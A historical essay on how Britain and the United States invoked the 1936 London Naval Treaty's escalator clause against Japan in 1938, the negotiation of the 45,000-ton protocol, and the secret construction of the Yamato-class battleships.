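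## Early 1938: invoking the clause without proof

Once the gun limit rose to 16 inches, the main restraint on battleships under the 1936 treaty was the 35,000-ton limit. Article 25 let Britain, the United States and France exceed it if a state outside the treaty authorised, built or acquired a ship that broke the limits. Japan was the obvious candidate, but it published nothing about its new battleships, and nobody had a right under the treaty to inspect them. In February 1938 the three governments asked Japan directly and warned that they would take silence as confirmation. Japan refused to answer, and at the end of March Britain and the United States invoked the article.

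### The reports and the notes to Tokyo

As early as December 1936, naval attachés in Tokyo thought that Japan could build battleships of up to 50,000 tons. By early 1938 newspapers were printing lower but more definite figures. The New Zealand Herald's *Strong Cruisers* (1938) carried a New York Times report that officials in Washington were convinced Japan was building or planning one or two ships of 43,000 tons, "largely for show purposes". According to the same cable, the New York Herald Tribune had learned that "Her Navy's model basin" had tested hull models of up to 46,000 tons. In the cable, "Her" follows a sentence about Japan, but an American newspaper was more likely to know about the American navy's tests. TIME nevertheless gave 46,000 tons as the size of the ships that the three governments had heard about.

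The governments did not publish their sources or a figure. In his instructions to Ambassador Grew in Tokyo on 3 February, Cordell Hull, the American secretary of state, cited "persistent reports" that Japan was building, or contemplated building, ships beyond the limits. Prosecutors later read the instructions out at the Tokyo war crimes trial (International Military Tribunal for the Far East, *Record of Proceedings*, 1946). Anthony Eden, still the British foreign secretary, used similar language in the Commons on 7 February (Hansard, 1938). Article 25 applied once a government had authorised a ship, so reports that Japan was only contemplating one would not have been enough, even if true.

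The reports also concerned cruisers. American naval experts worried less about the battleships than about an unknown number of fast, heavily armed cruisers like Germany's pocket battleships. Though far below 35,000 tons, such ships could break the treaty by falling into the gap it left between cruisers and capital ships.

The British and Americans discussed the reports, brought in the French, and agreed that the three governments would each deliver much the same note in Tokyo on 5 February. American officials described the notes as simultaneous and parallel, not joint. The distinction mattered in Washington, where a senator was asking whether the administration had made a secret arrangement with Britain. Hull replied that no alliance or understanding existed, according to the Grey River Argus' *Armament Rivalry* (1938).

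All three governments told Japan that, unless it gave explicit assurances that the reports were unfounded, they would have to treat them as authentic. The chronology *Events Leading Up to World War II* quotes this passage. The British note, printed in the Manawatu Standard's *Text of Notes* (1938), asked for an answer by 20 February because Britain would soon publish its naval estimates and had to tell the other treaty powers what it meant to build. If Japan did not reply, or replied without the information and assurances, Britain would be "compelled to assume" that Japan had done one of the three things named in Article 25: constructing, acquiring or authorising ships outside the limits. Britain would then consult the other treaty powers and "resume full liberty of action".

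The notes also offered talks on future limits for tonnage and guns, so Japan could have answered without simply submitting to the 1936 treaty. Even so, the *New Zealand Herald*'s cable called the British note "virtually an ultimatum", and the German newspaper *Hamburger Fremdenblatt* attacked all three notes as extremely warlike. It also thought a gathering of British and American warships at Singapore, which coincided with Roosevelt's recent rearmament message, was meant to pressure Japan.

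Roosevelt had sent that message to Congress on 28 January, eight days before the notes, and the American navy had already drafted plans for battleships above 35,000 tons. The American government was therefore judging reports that, if accepted, would permit ships its own navy was designing. That is a reason to ask how good the reports were, though it is not evidence that anyone invented them.

Another weakness of the procedure was that it could identify a government that refused to answer but not one that lied. If Japan had replied that it was building nothing above 35,000 tons, the three powers could not have checked, and they would have found it difficult to escalate after asking for exactly that assurance.

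### Japan's reply of 12 February

Japanese officials rejected the request within days. On 7 February, after a meeting between Prince Konoye, the premier, and Admiral Yonai, the navy minister, a semi-official announcement called it an "unreasonable inquiry". A navy ministry official had already said that an assurance about 35,000 tons would be a step back towards "the yoke of the ratio system". Three days later, a spokesman named Noda said that Japan would probably attend a new conference if it started from a common upper limit on the number and size of ships, according to *Common Upper Limit Wanted*, a press cable from Tokyo. He added that the other powers had begun to expand their fleets scarcely a year after ratifying a treaty that limited only the size and guns of ships, and took this as proof that the Japanese proposal was fairer.

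Japan's formal reply came on 12 February, eight days before the deadline. An extraordinary cabinet meeting had approved it, and Koki Hirota, the foreign minister, had taken it to the Emperor. The Evening Star's *Details Refused* (1938) gives the fullest report of it. Japan complained that the three powers were treating it as though it had violated treaties it had never signed. It said it had no intention of possessing a navy that menaced other countries, and it thought that exchanging information about ships would not lead to fair disarmament unless the powers also limited numbers. It would join talks at any time if they gave priority to limiting numbers.

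Japan also saw "no logical reasoning" in the assumption that it must be building ships outside the treaty limits because it would not supply information. A statement issued with the reply said that Japan was trying to protect itself with a navy that was small compared with the British and American navies, and so could not risk disclosing its plans. The statement added that Britain had embarked on a "colossal armament programme", which the United States was apparently following, so it was unfair to give Japan's silence as the reason for further expansion.

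The explanation is plausible for some kinds of secrecy, since a weaker navy may gain from keeping its opponent unsure how many ships it will have, how fast they are or where their armour is thin. But the powers would have accepted a statement that no Japanese battleship would exceed 35,000 tons, which would not have disclosed a design or a building schedule. Japan would not give one, and it did not deny the reports.

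Eden told the Commons on 14 February that Japan had refused both the assurances and the proposed talks on tonnage and guns (Hansard). Japan offered instead to discuss numerical limits, the subject on which the 1935–36 conference had failed. American experts told the New York Times that the reply repeated almost exactly the language Japan's delegates had used there. According to the Evening Star's report, the United States and Britain might have accepted a common upper limit in principle if Japan had assured them that it would not build battleships "feverishly" while they built none. Japan had never given that assurance. Senator William King, who had objected to the 1936 treaty because it left Japan outside, wanted Roosevelt to call a new conference, but the proposal attracted little attention.

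Officials in Washington took the reply as a challenge to an unlimited building race. The New York Times correspondent expected the United States to consult London and Paris, mostly to appear united with them, and then to escalate regardless of what they decided.

### How much the refusal proved

Japan was right that its refusal did not prove anything by itself. How strongly it supported the reports depends on how likely Japan would have been to refuse if it had been building nothing above 35,000 tons. Suppose Japan was certain to refuse if it was building larger ships, and had an even chance of refusing if it was not. The refusal would then have doubled the odds that the ships existed, so someone who had thought the reports as likely to be false as true should have come to believe them at two to one. If Japan would have refused in either case, the refusal should not have changed anyone's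 mind.

Japan's earlier conduct suggests that it might well have refused in either case. It had rejected limits on size without limits on number since the 1935–36 conference, and in June 1937 it told the Americans that restricting quality alone would only drive navies to compete in quantity. Its policy of secrecy also dated from 1936, and neither position depended on the size of a particular battleship.

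On the other side, if Japan really intended to stay within 35,000 tons, it had much to gain from saying so. The assurance would have kept three other navies, two of them larger than its own, to the same limit until the end of 1942. Japan may have given up this large advantage on principle, since its officials did treat any promise about quality as a return to the ratio system. The refusal therefore deserved some weight as evidence, though much less than the governments gave it in their notes. Most of the case still rested on the reports, and the governments never said where these came from.

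The New Zealand Herald's *Japan's Evasive Reply* (1938), an editorial of 15 February, called it "perfectly reasonable" to regard the secrecy as sinister, since Japan would have been the first to complain if Britain or America had done the same. The editorial also pointed to Japan's use of its navy against China, which was a good reason to distrust its assurance that it menaced nobody but was not evidence about the displacement of its battleships.

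If the inference had been wrong, the three powers would have abandoned a limit that Japan was observing and given Japan a reason to build the ships they had accused it of building. The method could also be abused, because a party that wanted to escape the limits needed only rumours and a question it knew the outsider would refuse to answer.

But waiting for proof would have put the parties at a disadvantage. A battleship took about four years to build, so if they had learned the size of a Japanese ship only on its completion in 1942, a ship begun in response would not have been ready until 1946. Some information would probably have leaked sooner. A strict standard of proof would still have given every outsider a reason to build in secret, since secrecy would have kept the parties bound for years, whereas building openly would have released them at once.

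The parties could have taken a middle course. Guns and turrets took longest to make, and the treaty did not stop a government from designing a larger ship and ordering its guns while it looked for better evidence. This would have shortened the delay without ending the 35,000-ton limit. But it would have meant spending money on a larger design that might never be built, and Britain was about to fix that year's programme.

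### Article 25 or Article 26

On 18 February the Foreign Office told Herschel Johnson, the American chargé in London, that it hoped to hold informal talks with the Americans and French the following week. *The Chargé in the United Kingdom (Johnson) to the Secretary of State* (Johnson, 1938) reports that the British assumed and hoped the United States would not act before then. American officials, however, did not yet agree among themselves. *Memorandum by the Chief of the Division of European Affairs (Moffat)* describes a dispute between the navy and Norman Davis, who had led the American delegation in 1936.

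The navy wanted the United States to invoke the clause alone, so that it could build what it thought necessary without any other government's agreement. Davis replied that the Americans had approached Japan together with the British and received the same answer at the same time, so they should now draw the same conclusion together. Otherwise they would be "out on a limb" in relation to Japan. Davis also thought it a mistake for the United States to take the lead in destroying a kind of limitation it had done much to create. He argued that the world would have to come back to disarmament eventually, and that a unilateral American departure covering every type of ship would make the next treaty much harder to negotiate.

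They also disagreed about which types of ship to include. Davis wanted to lift the limits only for the types in which the United States planned to exceed them. The navy wanted to lift them for all types and tell the British that it had no present intention of exceeding them except in capital ships. It could then have changed its plans without giving the British another notice.

The third disagreement was about evidence. The navy wanted to use Article 25, but Davis objected that the United States could not certify that Japan had authorised, built or acquired a ship outside the limits. He preferred Article 26, which covered any other change of circumstances that a party thought had materially affected its security. Using it would not have required Washington to assert anything about Japanese shipbuilding.

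Hull at first took Davis's side. In a telegram of 8 March, *The Secretary of State to the Chargé in the United Kingdom (Johnson)*, Hull (1938) wrote that there was "no completely convincing evidence" that a non-party had authorised, constructed or acquired such a vessel, and that using Article 25 was therefore "open to serious objection". He thought it was Japan's refusal to provide information that affected American security. Roosevelt marked the telegram "OK F.D.R.", so he knew that his government could not prove what Article 25 required.

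A month earlier the United States had told Japan that it would have to treat the reports as authentic. The two positions were barely compatible, because a government can say how it will act on a report without claiming to know that it is true. But Article 25 referred to ships that existed or that a government had authorised, and did not mention what the parties might assume.

Article 26 required only an opinion, but it covered only the current year's programme, whereas Article 25, as Moffat noted, would lift the limits on each ship for the life of the treaty. Hull tried to get round this by reading "depart" and "departures" as covering the size of ships as well as their number, a strained reading of an article about programmes. A critic could also have said that Article 26 excluded the circumstances covered by Article 25, and that these plainly included a suspected oversized battleship built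 by a country outside the treaty. Japanese secrecy was not much of a change either, since Japan had announced it before the treaty came into force.

The Americans had to choose between an article whose condition they could not prove and one that probably did not give them what they wanted. Davis had the better case on the merits. If the evidence was weak, a one-year exception would have limited the damage from a mistake and let the parties review the evidence before the next programme. Article 25 gave the largest release, until the end of 1942, on evidence that Hull considered incomplete. On the other hand, a battleship takes years to build, and a government might not have wanted to begin one under a permission that others could call doubtful.

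Hull gave way on the choice of article within about two weeks. Joseph Kennedy, the new American ambassador in London, had sent a draft note on 12 March. Hull replied in *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in the United Kingdom (Kennedy)* that he still believed the legal position would be "less vulnerable" under Article 26 but would not insist on it if the other parties preferred Article 25. He also proposed a new last paragraph for the draft, which gave Japan's refusal to provide information as the reason for escalating and stated that this refusal left the treaty governments "no alternative" but to accept reports that Japan was building or had authorised capital ships outside the limits.

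This wording moved Hull's argument from Article 26 to Article 25. His telegram of 8 March had treated the refusal as a danger to American security in its own right. The new paragraph treated it as a reason to believe the reports, which the governments could then cite for the ship that Article 25 required. They had to claim only that Japan had left them with no better information than the reports, not that they had seen evidence of construction.

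Hull attached conditions. The United States wanted freedom over guns as well as tonnage, and had "no intention whatsoever" of fixing an upper limit on either during the life of the treaty. Officials at the British Admiralty had suggested an Anglo-American meeting without the French, but Hull also insisted that the French stay in the talks because he did not want the two governments to appear to be making a private bargain. If anyone seemed to be dragging out the negotiations, the United States might act on its own.

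### The notifications of March 1938

Eden had resigned on 20 February, the day of the deadline, over a quarrel with the prime minister about Italy, so Lord Halifax, his successor as foreign secretary, sent the British note to Kennedy. The U.S. State Department's *Protocol signed June 30, 1938* lists the note among the American papers from late March. The governments published the texts on 1 April. According to the Waikato Times' *Navy Strength* (1938), Britain announced that it found it necessary to use its right to depart from the treaty's limits because of reports that Japan was building or had authorised capital ships of a tonnage outside those limits. Since Japan had refused to say that these reports were ill-founded, Britain had "no alternative but to regard them as being substantially correct".

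The American note was similar but also covered the calibre of the guns. The February notes had complained of Japanese cruisers too, yet the March notifications applied only to capital ships. Davis had therefore got his way on acting together with Britain and on limiting the types of ship, while the navy had got its way on Article 25. Britain sent matching notes to Germany and the Soviet Union, whose agreements with it contained similar provisions.

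The notes also did not fully satisfy Article 25's requirement that a party tell the others "precisely the nature and extent" of its proposed departure. Britain replied that the extent would depend on consultation, and the United States had refused to name any maximum. Leaving the figure open was sensible in one way, because the parties did not know how large the Japanese ships were and could agree on one during the three months before anyone could build. But the notice was supposed to let the other parties know what to expect, and on 1 April they knew only that two parties no longer considered themselves bound by the 35,000-ton limit.

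France declined to join Britain and the United States in invoking the clause. It had sent its own note to Tokyo in February and had taken part in the talks, but it did not think suspicion of Japan justified building larger ships. It would not use the clause unless another European power built a battleship of more than 35,000 tons. French policy depended mainly on the navies of Germany and Italy. Italy had announced new battleships in January, and Germany had annexed Austria in March.

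In Tokyo, the Domei news agency reported that naval circles regretted the American decision. They accused the United States of acting on a long-held desire for more heavily armed ships that could operate overseas. (The printed cable names Japan here instead of the United States, almost certainly in error.) They repeated that secrecy was indispensable to the weaker navy. If the United States built ships above 35,000 tons, they said, Japan would have to change its plans and build bigger ones as well. Japan had already begun a ship far larger than any the reports had described.

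## April to December 1938: agreeing on 45,000 tons

Britain and the United States gave notice under Article 25 on 31 March 1938, so no party could lay down a battleship above 35,000 tons until the end of June. Until then they had to consult and try to keep their departures from the treaty small. Britain and France wanted to agree on a new limit, but the United States had said in March that it would not accept one while the treaty lasted. If the three months ended without an agreement, each government could build as large as it liked.

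The wait also gave Japan a last chance to make the larger ships unnecessary. Shortly before 1 March, its ambassador in London had gone to the Foreign Office on his own initiative to ask what assurances would be enough. Johnson reported to Washington that Japan would have to state that it had not built, was not building and did not currently intend to build any ship outside the limits during the life of the treaty. It would also have to give figures for its largest tonnages and guns, and warn the other powers before departing from them. In return it could receive similar information, and Britain would tell Parliament only that the assurances were satisfactory.

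These terms partly met Japan's complaint that it could not safely disclose its plans. The Foreign Office told the Americans that it "knew" the ambassador had reported the conversation to Tokyo, but it had little hope of a result. Japan gave no assurance. On 4 July R. A. Butler, a junior Foreign Office minister, told the Commons that Japan had been unwilling to give any information before or during the talks (Hansard, 1938). He saw no use in approaching Japan again.

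### Three positions in April

The consultation opened at the Foreign Office on 12 April, with Admiral Chatfield presiding. According to Kennedy, the French naval expert De Leuze regretted that any departure from the treaty limits was necessary and wanted it kept as narrow as possible. He feared that without a new ceiling the continental navies would begin larger battleships, and that the competition would then spread to smaller ships. France therefore wanted the three governments to agree on a figure and publish it quickly.

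Chatfield had more immediate reasons for wanting a figure. Britain's agreements with Germany and the Soviet Union obliged it to tell both governments what it would build, and the Commons was pressing for the new programme. He also thought Britain and the United States should not abandon limits on ship size after defending them together for years, and he reminded the Americans that their own delegation had supplied the wording of Article 25. British officials insisted that any reasonable limit, even a high one, was better than none. If Washington could not name an exact limit, they would accept an approximate figure that it knew it would not exceed.

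This was candid, but it weakened Britain's position by revealing to the Americans that Britain would probably accept whatever figure they named. Britain itself preferred about 42,000 tons. Kennedy explained in a March cable that the Admiralty believed this size would give a well-balanced ship with nine 16-inch guns. The Black Vault, an online archive of government files, holds a summary of the cable.

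Britain was not worried about American battleships. Papers Past's *Strength of Navies*, a cable of early April, quotes The Times as arguing that Britain had no reason to match American ships of 40,000 to 45,000 tons, since the British public had long thought war with America inconceivable. But any freedom the treaty powers gained to build larger ships would also extend to Germany and the Soviet Union through their agreements with Britain. The Wairarapa Times-Age's *Size of Battleships* (1938) reported a hint in Hermann Göring's newspaper, the *National Zeitung*, that Germany could begin 42,000-ton battleships as soon as Britain did, because its naval treaty with Britain did not regulate the size of ships. That was true of the 1935 agreement, which fixed a ratio between the fleets, but not of the 1937 one. Even so, the hint gave some support to the French fear.

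According to the same report, the United States did not want to commit itself while it was uncertain about Japan's plans. If Japan was building cruisers of 16,000 to 18,000 tons, as rumoured, the United States would answer with its battleships and leave the cruiser limits alone. That would have confined the departure from the treaty limits to battleships, but it also gave the Americans another reason to leave battleship size undecided.

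### The American offer

The United States took three weeks to change its position. On 3 May Hull told Kennedy that it could accept a limit of 45,000 tons, but no lower, and would keep to the existing 16-inch limit for guns. In March Hull had wanted no limit on either.

The British evidently pressed for a smaller ship, because Hull defended the figure a few days later. He wrote that it came from a careful study of American needs, and that the United States had agreed to any limit at all largely because of the British arguments. Kennedy was to tell the British that the parties could either accept 45,000 tons and 16-inch guns or recognise that they had failed to agree, in which case each power "would retain complete freedom". Roosevelt approved the telegram.

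The design of Article 25 made this a strong position. If the governments failed to agree, the 35,000-ton limit would lapse for all of them, so the one least worried about unlimited building could set the new figure. The United States had the money and shipyards for a race and no European rival to worry about, while Britain and France had both said they feared having no limit. If the rule had kept 35,000 tons in force until everyone accepted a new figure, France could have held out for one much lower than 45,000 tons. But Roosevelt had wanted an escape clause in 1935 precisely so that other governments could not hold the United States to the limits.

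In early June, the Wairarapa Times-Age's *Naval Limits* (1938) carried an Associated Press report that described the expected agreement as a compromise between a British proposal for 42,000 tons and an American one for 18-inch guns and unlimited tonnage. This makes the Americans sound more accommodating than they were. In his telegrams, Hull refused to rule out larger guns but did not propose them, and on tonnage Britain moved up to the only figure Washington offered.

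### Why 45,000 tons

The American navy had designed a 45,000-ton battleship before the consultation began. According to the Auckland Star's *51,000-Ton Battleships?* (1938), a cable of 17 March, the navy had completed plans for ships of 43,200, 45,000 and 51,000 tons, and Roosevelt would choose among them. The largest would have carried 18-inch guns. The 45,000-ton design had the advantage of needing no gun above the existing limit, and its size was close to the 43,000 to 46,000 tons newspapers attributed to the Japanese ships.

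*Montana class genesis* (2019), a design history on a warship enthusiasts' website, explains why the navy wanted more than 35,000 tons. Its first two new battleships lacked proper protection against 16-inch shells. The next class, the *South Dakota*, was better protected, but the limit restricted further improvement. Designers then worked in parallel on a fast battleship, which became the *Iowa* class, and a heavier ship, which grew into the *Montana* class. The article attributes the extra 10,000 tons to the notice of March 1938, but no government agreed to that figure until the June protocol.

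The fast ship came first. In January 1939 a Washington cable in Papers Past reported that the navy had completed designs for two 45,000-ton ships that could exceed 33 knots and would cost an unofficially estimated $110 million each. They would carry nine 16-inch guns, the same number as the 35,000-ton ships then under construction. Much of the added weight in the *Iowa* class went into a longer hull and more powerful engines, which made it about five knots faster than the *South Dakota* class. The two classes had side armour of about the same thickness, although the cable had said the extra tonnage would go into thicker armour.

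The Panama Canal set one of the ship's dimensions. The larger navy yards were on the Atlantic coast and the likely enemy was in the Pacific, so the navy wanted battleships that could use the canal, whose locks were 110 feet wide. Rogers, in *Devlopment of the World's Fastest Battleships*, describes how the designers allowed a beam (the width of the hull) of just over 108 feet. They multiplied this by 7.96, a ratio of length to beam that they had found by experiment, to get the length at the waterline. A rule of thumb from model tests then linked that length to speed:

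108.17 × 7.96 ≈ 860 feet

1.19 × √860 ≈ 35 knots

The canal made ships larger than 45,000 tons awkward to design, though it did not alone determine that figure, since a designer could have chosen a shorter hull or thinner armour. A designer who wanted much more armour or a fourth turret could not widen the hull to carry the weight, and would have had to make the ship longer or deeper. The January cable mentioned that Roosevelt might ask Congress for a third set of locks. Japan's navy did not need the canal, so its designers did not have to limit a battleship's width to fit the locks.

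Congress authorised new battleships on terms that matched the 45,000-ton figure, though it still had to vote the money separately. The U.S. Congress' *An Act To establish the composition of the United States Navy* (1938), which Roosevelt approved on 17 May, added 105,000 tons of capital ships to the 525,000 that the Washington treaty had allowed, enough for three battleships of 35,000 tons. If the President decided that battleships under construction abroad made larger ones necessary, the addition rose to 135,000 tons, enough for three of 45,000. The act did not mention 45,000 tons, and Hull had named the figure to the British two weeks earlier. The act's larger allowance and Hull's figure probably both came from the navy's designs.

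This proviso was a second American escalator clause, separate from the treaty's. It left the decision to the President alone and did not require him to find that a state outside the treaty had broken any limit, so British or French ships could have triggered it too. In Section 9 of the act, Congress welcomed a new naval conference and let the President suspend authorised construction to comply with any resulting treaty, except for ships already under construction. The act would therefore not have allowed the United States to stop work on the first 45,000-ton ships to meet a lower limit once their keels were laid.

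### The protocol of 30 June

Hull had suggested settling the matter through an exchange of identical notes. Kennedy reported that Sir Alexander Cadogan of the Foreign Office submitted a draft protocol instead at a meeting on 2 June. The British planned separate protocols with Germany and the Soviet Union. They would keep Poland and Italy informed, and would wait to ratify their new agreement with Poland until Poland had accepted the same change.

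Representatives of Britain, France and the United States signed the protocol in London on 30 June 1938. It raised the limit from 35,000 tons to 45,000 and left the gun limit at 16 inches, where it had stood since April 1937. Canada, Australia, New Zealand and India had not taken part directly in the talks but consented in notes to the American and French embassies.

The protocol was signed just as the three months that had begun on 31 March ended. According to the UK Parliament's official record, *Protocol modifying the Treaty of the 25th March, 1936* (1938), it came into force on the day of signature, so the 45,000-ton limit directly replaced the 35,000-ton one. If the parties had still been negotiating in July, Britain and the United States could have begun ships of any size, and a government that had already laid a larger keel would have had little reason to sign.

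Neither country used its new right at once. The American designs were not ready until January 1939. Britain ordered its two ships on 21 February, according to the annual Admiralty statement reprinted in the Hongkong Telegraph's *Rise In Navy Estimates For 1939* (1939).

### Lower limits by promise

Duff Cooper, the navy minister, announced the protocol to the Commons on the day of signature. Hansard (1938) records his admission that 45,000 tons was more than the government had wanted but "the lowest figure on which agreement could be reached". He added that Britain had told all its naval treaty partners that it did not intend "for the present" to build any capital ship above 40,000 tons, and that it trusted the other European naval powers to do the same. The two battleships of the 1938 programme would carry 16-inch guns and stay within that figure.

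Papers Past's *New Battleships*, a press cable from the day before, had forecast a British figure of 42,000 tons. Duff Cooper did not explain why the announced figure was lower. The cable also reported that France still held to its April position of 35,000 tons unless a continental power went higher. It noted that Britain would no longer have the world's largest battleship, and attributed this concession to the end of naval rivalry with the United States.

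The three governments thus signed one limit and expected to build to three:

| | Position in April 1938 | Limit under the protocol | Stated intention |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | No limit | 45,000 tons | Nothing lower |
| Britain | About 42,000 tons | 45,000 tons | 40,000 tons for the present |
| France | As small a departure as possible | 45,000 tons | 35,000 tons unless a continental power went higher |

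The French promise worked like a small escalator clause. A German, Italian or Soviet battleship above 35,000 tons would have triggered it, but a Japanese or American one would not. As with Article 25, France first had to find out about such a ship, though Germany and the Soviet Union had at least promised to report most of their battleships.

The lower figures might have been more secure if the protocol itself had set them, allowing 45,000 tons to the United States and 40,000 to everyone in Europe. But equal limits had been part of the 1936 treaty's appeal, and Germany and Italy were unlikely to accept a smaller maximum than the Americans. Britain could ask them to follow its example but could not compel them to, and its own promise lasted only "for the present".

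### Germany, the Soviet Union and Italy

Germany accepted the new limit the same day. UK Parliament's *Protocol modifying the Anglo-German Agreement of 17 July 1937* (1938) records that this second protocol was signed and took effect on 30 June. The Soviet Union followed about a week later, according to the Timaru Herald's *Naval Policy* (1938). The treaty powers had escalated because of Japan, but Germany and the Soviet Union also gained the right to build battleships 10,000 tons larger than before.

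Using the right to build larger battleships would have left Germany with fewer of them unless Britain added tonnage too, because the 1935 agreement still held the German fleet to 35 per cent of British tonnage. When an MP asked whether the protocol affected that agreement, Duff Cooper answered that the proportions would remain exactly the same. If British capital ships had totalled 525,000 tons, the old Washington figure, Germany could have had 183,750 tons, enough for five ships of 35,000 tons or four of 45,000.

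This check lasted less than a year, until Germany renounced the ratio in April 1939. In its memorandum, which WW2DB (1939) reprints, Germany promised to keep the limits on individual ships and presented this as helping to avoid an unlimited arms race. The promise was easier to make than a year earlier because the limit was now 45,000 tons.

Germany had meanwhile used other provisions in its agreements with Britain. In December 1938, according to the Hongkong Telegraph, it gave notice that it would build submarines up to the full British tonnage. It also announced that two cruisers under construction would carry 8-inch guns instead of 6-inch ones. These were evidently the fourth and fifth heavy cruisers, which it had said it would build only if special circumstances compelled it to. In its statement, the Admiralty accepted that Germany had reserved the right to do both. These steps did not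 depend on the protocol, but they suggest that Britain's hope that the European powers would build less than they were entitled to was unlikely to be met.

Italy benefited most from the timing. In negotiations with Britain in April 1938, about two weeks after the notices under Article 25, it promised to join the 1936 treaty. It joined on 2 December and accepted the protocol the same day. Italy had had no treaty limit on battleship size since the Washington treaty expired at the end of 1936, and the limit it now accepted was 45,000 tons.

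### Whether consultation made the departure smaller

The protocol set the limit at the highest figure any government had proposed, which suggests that the talks did little except record what the United States wanted. Hull's account supports this, since he based the figure on American needs and refused to go below it. The navy had also designed the *Iowa* before the three governments met, so the consultation probably did not reduce the ship's tonnage.

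But Hull also wrote that the United States would not have set a limit without the British arguments, and he had no obvious reason to flatter Britain in a telegram to his own ambassador. His March instructions, which refused any maximum, support this. The protocol ruled out the 51,000-ton design with 18-inch guns, which the navy had seriously considered and might have returned to once it knew more about Japan. It also kept Germany, the Soviet Union and later Italy below 45,000 tons on paper, which mattered more to Britain and France than to the United States.

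The discussions in Europe may even have lowered Britain's figure. Britain had wanted 42,000 tons in April but promised 40,000 in June, after losing the argument over the general limit. The treaty could no longer hold the continental navies to a modest size, so Britain's example was the main remaining influence that might restrain them, and a smaller British ship set a better example.

The American promise was tested only briefly. On 2 October 1939, a month after war began in Europe, Hull (1939) suspended all American obligations under the treaty because several other parties had already suspended theirs. The navy's heavier design later grew to about 60,000 tons and became too wide for the existing canal locks. This growth is some evidence that the 45,000-ton limit had mattered to American designers for the fifteen months it lasted, though the war had also changed what the navy thought it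 needed.

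## The ships that were built and the judgement of historians

When Britain, France and the United States signed the protocol of June 1938, they thought a limit of 45,000 tons and 16-inch guns would let them match Japan's new battleships. The Japanese ships exceeded that limit by about 19,000 tons and carried 18.1-inch guns. Germany and Italy had meanwhile falsely told other governments that their new battleships displaced 35,000 tons.

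The table gives displacements in the treaties' tons of 2,240 pounds.

| Ship | Keel laid | Size given to other governments | Actual standard displacement | Main guns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Littorio* (Italy) | October 1934 | 35,000 tons | About 40,700 tons | Nine 15-inch |
| *Bismarck* (Germany) | July 1936 | 35,000 tons | About 41,000 tons | Eight 15-inch |
| *Yamato* (Japan) | November 1937 | None | About 64,000 tons | Nine 18.1-inch |
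| *Lion* (Britain) | July 1939 | Not above 40,000 tons | About 40,550 tons, as designed | Nine 16-inch, as designed |

Only the British figure was roughly true. The *Lion* design, as Navy General Board describes it, was slightly over the 40,000 tons that Britain had told its treaty partners it would not exceed for the present, but well within the legal limit. Britain also had a practical reason to stay near 40,000 tons, because, as Admiral Chatfield had pointed out during the 1938 talks, the home dockyards could not dock a ship more than 110 feet wide. A 45,000-ton ship that met British requirements would have been wider. Britain laid down the *Lion* and a sister ship in the summer of 1939, stopped work soon after the war began and never finished either.

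Some excess weight was normal even in navies that tried to comply. The *King George V*, for example, displaced about 36,700 tons, nearly 5 per cent over the limit. The *Littorio* and the *Bismarck* were 16 and 17 per cent over, too much to attribute to ordinary growth during construction.

### Right about Japan, wrong about the size

Published figures for the *Yamato* differ because some give its weight in trial condition, with fuel aboard. The design weights came to 69,100 metric tons in that condition, including 4,210 tons of fuel oil and 212 tons of reserve feed water, neither of which counted towards standard displacement:

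69,100 − 4,210 − 212 = 64,678 metric tons

This is about 63,700 treaty tons. Navy General Board's figure of more than 69,000 tons standard seems to be the trial weight.

In February 1938 the three governments told Japan that, without assurances, they would assume it was building or had authorised ships outside the limits. Japan had in fact ordered the *Yamato* in March 1937 and its sister ship, the *Musashi*, that June. Article 25 therefore already applied when the treaty came into force in July, eight months before anyone invoked it. Japan laid the *Yamato*'s keel at Kure three months before the February notes, and the *Musashi*'s at Nagasaki on 29 March 1938, two days before the British and American notices.

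Newspapers had underestimated the size, printing figures of 43,000 to 46,000 tons. A ship of 45,000 tons would have exceeded the old limit by 10,000 tons, but the real excess was about 29,000.

The reports about cruisers were false. Rumours of Japanese cruisers of about 17,000 tons with 11-inch guns persisted until at least 1941, and helped persuade the United States to order six large cruisers of the *Alaska* class. Japan had not designed such ships. When it learned of the *Alaska* class, it planned six large cruisers of its own in response. If the American navy had got its way in March 1938 and the limits had been lifted for every type of ship, the parties would have been free to respond to cruisers that did not exist. Davis's insistence on lifting the limits only for capital ships looks wise in retrospect.

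Japan had chosen very large battleships well before the 1936 treaty. Its navy began studying a ship with 18-inch guns in 1934, the year its delegates in London proposed abolishing battleships. According to Navypedia, designers prepared 24 versions in 1934 and 1935, ranging from 49,000 to 68,000 tons, and had settled on nine 18.1-inch guns and a speed of 27 knots by October 1935, two months before the treaty conference opened.

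The Japanese navy did not expect to win a race in numbers, so it wanted guns that outranged those of American battleships. It expected the Americans to keep their ships narrow enough for the Panama Canal, and calculated that the largest ship they could build in response would displace about 63,000 tons, carry ten 18-inch guns and make less than 23 knots. The *Yamato* was 127 feet wide, 17 feet too wide for the canal's locks.

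In 1936 the American naval attaché in Tokyo, Captain Fred Rogers, obtained an account of secret testimony to the Japanese parliament by Admiral Nagano, the navy minister. NavWeaps quotes Nagano as saying that freedom to build ships suited to Japan's needs would give it an advantage that "obviates the necessity for numerical equality". Japan's delegates were thus publicly demanding equal numbers under a common upper limit while its navy prepared to do without them.

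### How Japan kept the ships secret

The plan depended on the Americans not knowing about the guns, since the United States could also build 18-inch guns and had drawn up a battleship to carry them. According to NavWeaps, the Japanese navy therefore gave the 46 cm gun a false official designation, the 40 cm (15.7-inch) Type 94. The deception was still working in October 1943, when the Americans intercepted a message about "special type 40 cm" ammunition that strengthened their belief that the ships carried 16-inch guns.

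The *Musashi* was harder to hide than the *Yamato* because it stood on a slipway in a commercial shipyard across the water from part of Nagasaki. The yard put up screens and swore its workers to secrecy. If a man fell ill, the yard kept his job open to avoid telling a replacement the secret. The navy built a ship to carry the turrets from Kure.

Lawyers, Guns & Money's *Yamato* (2023) quotes a Japanese naval designer's 1953 account of the *Musashi*'s launch. The afternoon before, the yard closed every entrance to the slipway without notice and cut outside communications. The workers learned the hour of the launch only then, and they worked through the night to prepare. Guards kept people on the opposite shore from watching. At the end of the war the Japanese destroyed many of the records, so American investigators had to guess at much of the design history.

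Japanese officials usually refused to answer questions about the ships, but they seldom lied outright. In June 1939 Hanson Baldwin, naval correspondent of the New York Times, asked for a statement that Japan was not building battleships of 45,000 tons or more. He opposed the American ships of that size and hoped to use the answer against them. The navy ministry would neither confirm nor deny that Japan was building such ships. Some officers were willing to declare in writing that Japan was not building "super-battleships" and never would, but the navy minister overruled them. An admiral smiled when a navy spokesman once said in his presence that no Japanese ship of 40,000 or 45,000 tons was under construction. The statement was literally true, because the ships being built were larger.

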